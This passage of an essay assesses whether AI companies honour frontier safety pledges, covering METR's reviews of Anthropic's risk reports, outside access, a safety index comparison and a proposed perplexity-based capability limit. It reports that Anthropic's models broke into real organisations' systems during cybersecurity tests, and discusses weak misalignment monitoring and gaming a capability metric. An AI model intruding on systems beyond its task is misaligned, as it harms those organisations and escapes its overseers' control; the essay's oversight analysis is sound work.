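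The 17% is eight of 48 possible points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight, out of a possible 15 between them, so the companies with the most to steal averaged about half. Some of the zeros went to companies that hardly develop models, and Wang and colleagues accept that the commitment was a poor fit for them.

The lack of similar pressure is another reason for pessimism about frontier safety pledges. OpenAI and X acted quickly on AI-generated likenesses of real people when people or governments with some power over them complained. People who might die in an engineered pandemic have no union to represent them, and they cannot complain about a specific injury before it happens.

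### Reasons to expect something different

Platform labelling depends partly on other companies' generators, but a company can protect its own weights or delay its own model without anyone's help. In that respect, a frontier safety pledge is more like OpenAI's promise about Sora than like platform labelling.

Anthropic's reasons for revising its policy complicate this. The company could have paused whatever its rivals did, but it would have borne the disadvantage alone. Cooperation from other companies would have reduced that disadvantage, whereas labelling commitments can't be met without it. An agreement among developers could help in both cases, but a technical standard would solve most of the problem only for labelling.

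A company also suffers a larger share of the harm from a catastrophe than from a misleading video. If thieves copy its best model, it loses its most valuable asset. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme offers some support for this reasoning, since the studies described earlier found that members' plants had fewer accidents but did not cut pollution any faster. Companies may therefore be guarding their model weights better than Wang and colleagues' scores suggest.

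This incentive is limited because a company can lose no more than it owns, while a disaster could cost the rest of the world many times that. A level of caution that is sensible for shareholders may therefore be far too low for everyone else. Catastrophes are also rare, so a careless developer may look like a careful one for years, whereas a careless platform fails an upload test within a day.

### What outsiders can see

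Auditors of synthetic media rarely needed a company's permission, and anyone who doubted a result could repeat the test. Checking a frontier safety pledge usually requires access to internal records, so the company decides who sees them and what they may publish.

In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's case far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

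METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a careful reader of the public version would have been too reassured. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts, and METR changed no conclusions.

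METR had much wider access for two assessments published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is plausible, and METR was free to disclose that the redactions had happened, but readers have to rely on METR's account of what the evidence showed.

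Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a shared centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic can also withdraw any authority METR has, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor. METR has published criticisms despite its ties, but a more distant reviewer might have gone further.

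An outside review can be useful even when the reviewer has no legal powers, because preparing for it can lead a company to find problems itself. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that in August, while assembling records for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it, from January. The company then widened the search to some 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

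This kind of access is spreading. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). Regulators can also demand records without a company's consent. In October, the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents on their safety incidents and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

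Employees can also see whether a company is keeping its word. Under its policy, Anthropic gives most of its staff unredacted Risk Reports, lets them report breaches anonymously and does not use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns. No comparable group of informed insiders existed for the media promises. Protection varies by company, and the Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that barred disparaging remarks.

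### Do companies rank alike?

If keeping promises is a general habit, companies that did well in media audits should also do well on frontier safety. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index provides a rough check of this. Its panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Four of the nine also appeared in the September 2026 upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The table lists their index scores, which run from 0 to 4.3, beside the results for each company's generator and platform.

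| Company | Index score | Files from its generator that platforms labelled | Uploads that its platform labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.28 (1st of 4) | 4 of 7 (4th) | – |
| Google | 2.01 (2nd) | 7 of 7 (1st) | YouTube, 5 of 8 (2nd of 3) |
| Meta | 1.32 (3rd) | 2 of 3 (3rd) | Instagram, 14 of 17 (1st) |
| xAI | 0.65 (4th) | 6 of 7 (2nd) | X, 7 of 17 (3rd) |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For the generators it is −0.4, so companies with better safety scores did slightly worse. For the platforms it is 0.5, a moderate match.

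Neither result is strong evidence, because each ranks so few companies. The four generator companies could be ranked in 24 orders, and nine of those would disagree with the index at least as strongly as the actual ranking does. With three platforms, half of the possible orders would match the index at least as well as the actual one, and even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from chance would take about a dozen companies, more than the index covers.

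The comparison has other flaws. It excludes Anthropic, which came first in the index with 2.66, because Anthropic doesn't generate images or video. A generator's score also depends on how well other companies' platforms detect its marks. The two measures overlap slightly because watermarking is one of the 37 indicators, but the index's separate grades for safety frameworks put the four companies in the same order.

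OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the top three in both the index and Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House commitments. This agreement is easier to explain because both rely heavily on what companies publish.

### The proposal for capability limits

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

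To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. For a passage of N pieces with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in ten would score 10, and a better predictor would score lower. A limit would therefore be a minimum score, and a company would have to show that any model scoring below it was safe.

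Anthropic answered within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. This can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so the model could stay within the limit.

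The six features used to compare the media promises give a mixed picture of the proposal.

| Feature | Capability limits |
|---|---|
| Measurable | Partly: perplexity is a number, but "adequate safeguards" has no agreed test |
| One company can keep it alone | Technically yes, but the proposal is for an agreement among companies |
| Cheap outside test | Only with access to the model's probabilities, and to unreleased models |
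| Costs revenue or engagement | Yes, potentially more than any media promise |
| Watcher with leverage | None named so far |
| Law in force or dated | None that sets such limits |

The closest match is the elections accord, another joint commitment that no one is responsible for checking. The proposal improves on the accord by suggesting a number. Although the number was flawed, Kaplan could test the idea and explain what was wrong with it. Rival companies may also be useful monitors, because they understand the technology and would lose out if another signatory cheated, as the actors' union would if a studio did. But they would need to see inside one another's laboratories, which Anthropic's redactions were meant to prevent.

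Earlier calls for restraint faced the problem of who would act first. By July, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they could support slowing or pausing development. The Future of Life Institute noted that each call depended on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms they could all verify. None of the calls defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A standard measure helps define the trigger, but not what would end a pause or who would decide.

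A company could make its limit binding without waiting for an agreement by writing it into the framework it publishes under SB 53. California could then fine the company for passing the limit without the promised safeguards. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be trivial compared with the value of a leading model, so a public finding that the company had broken its own rule would be the greater deterrent.
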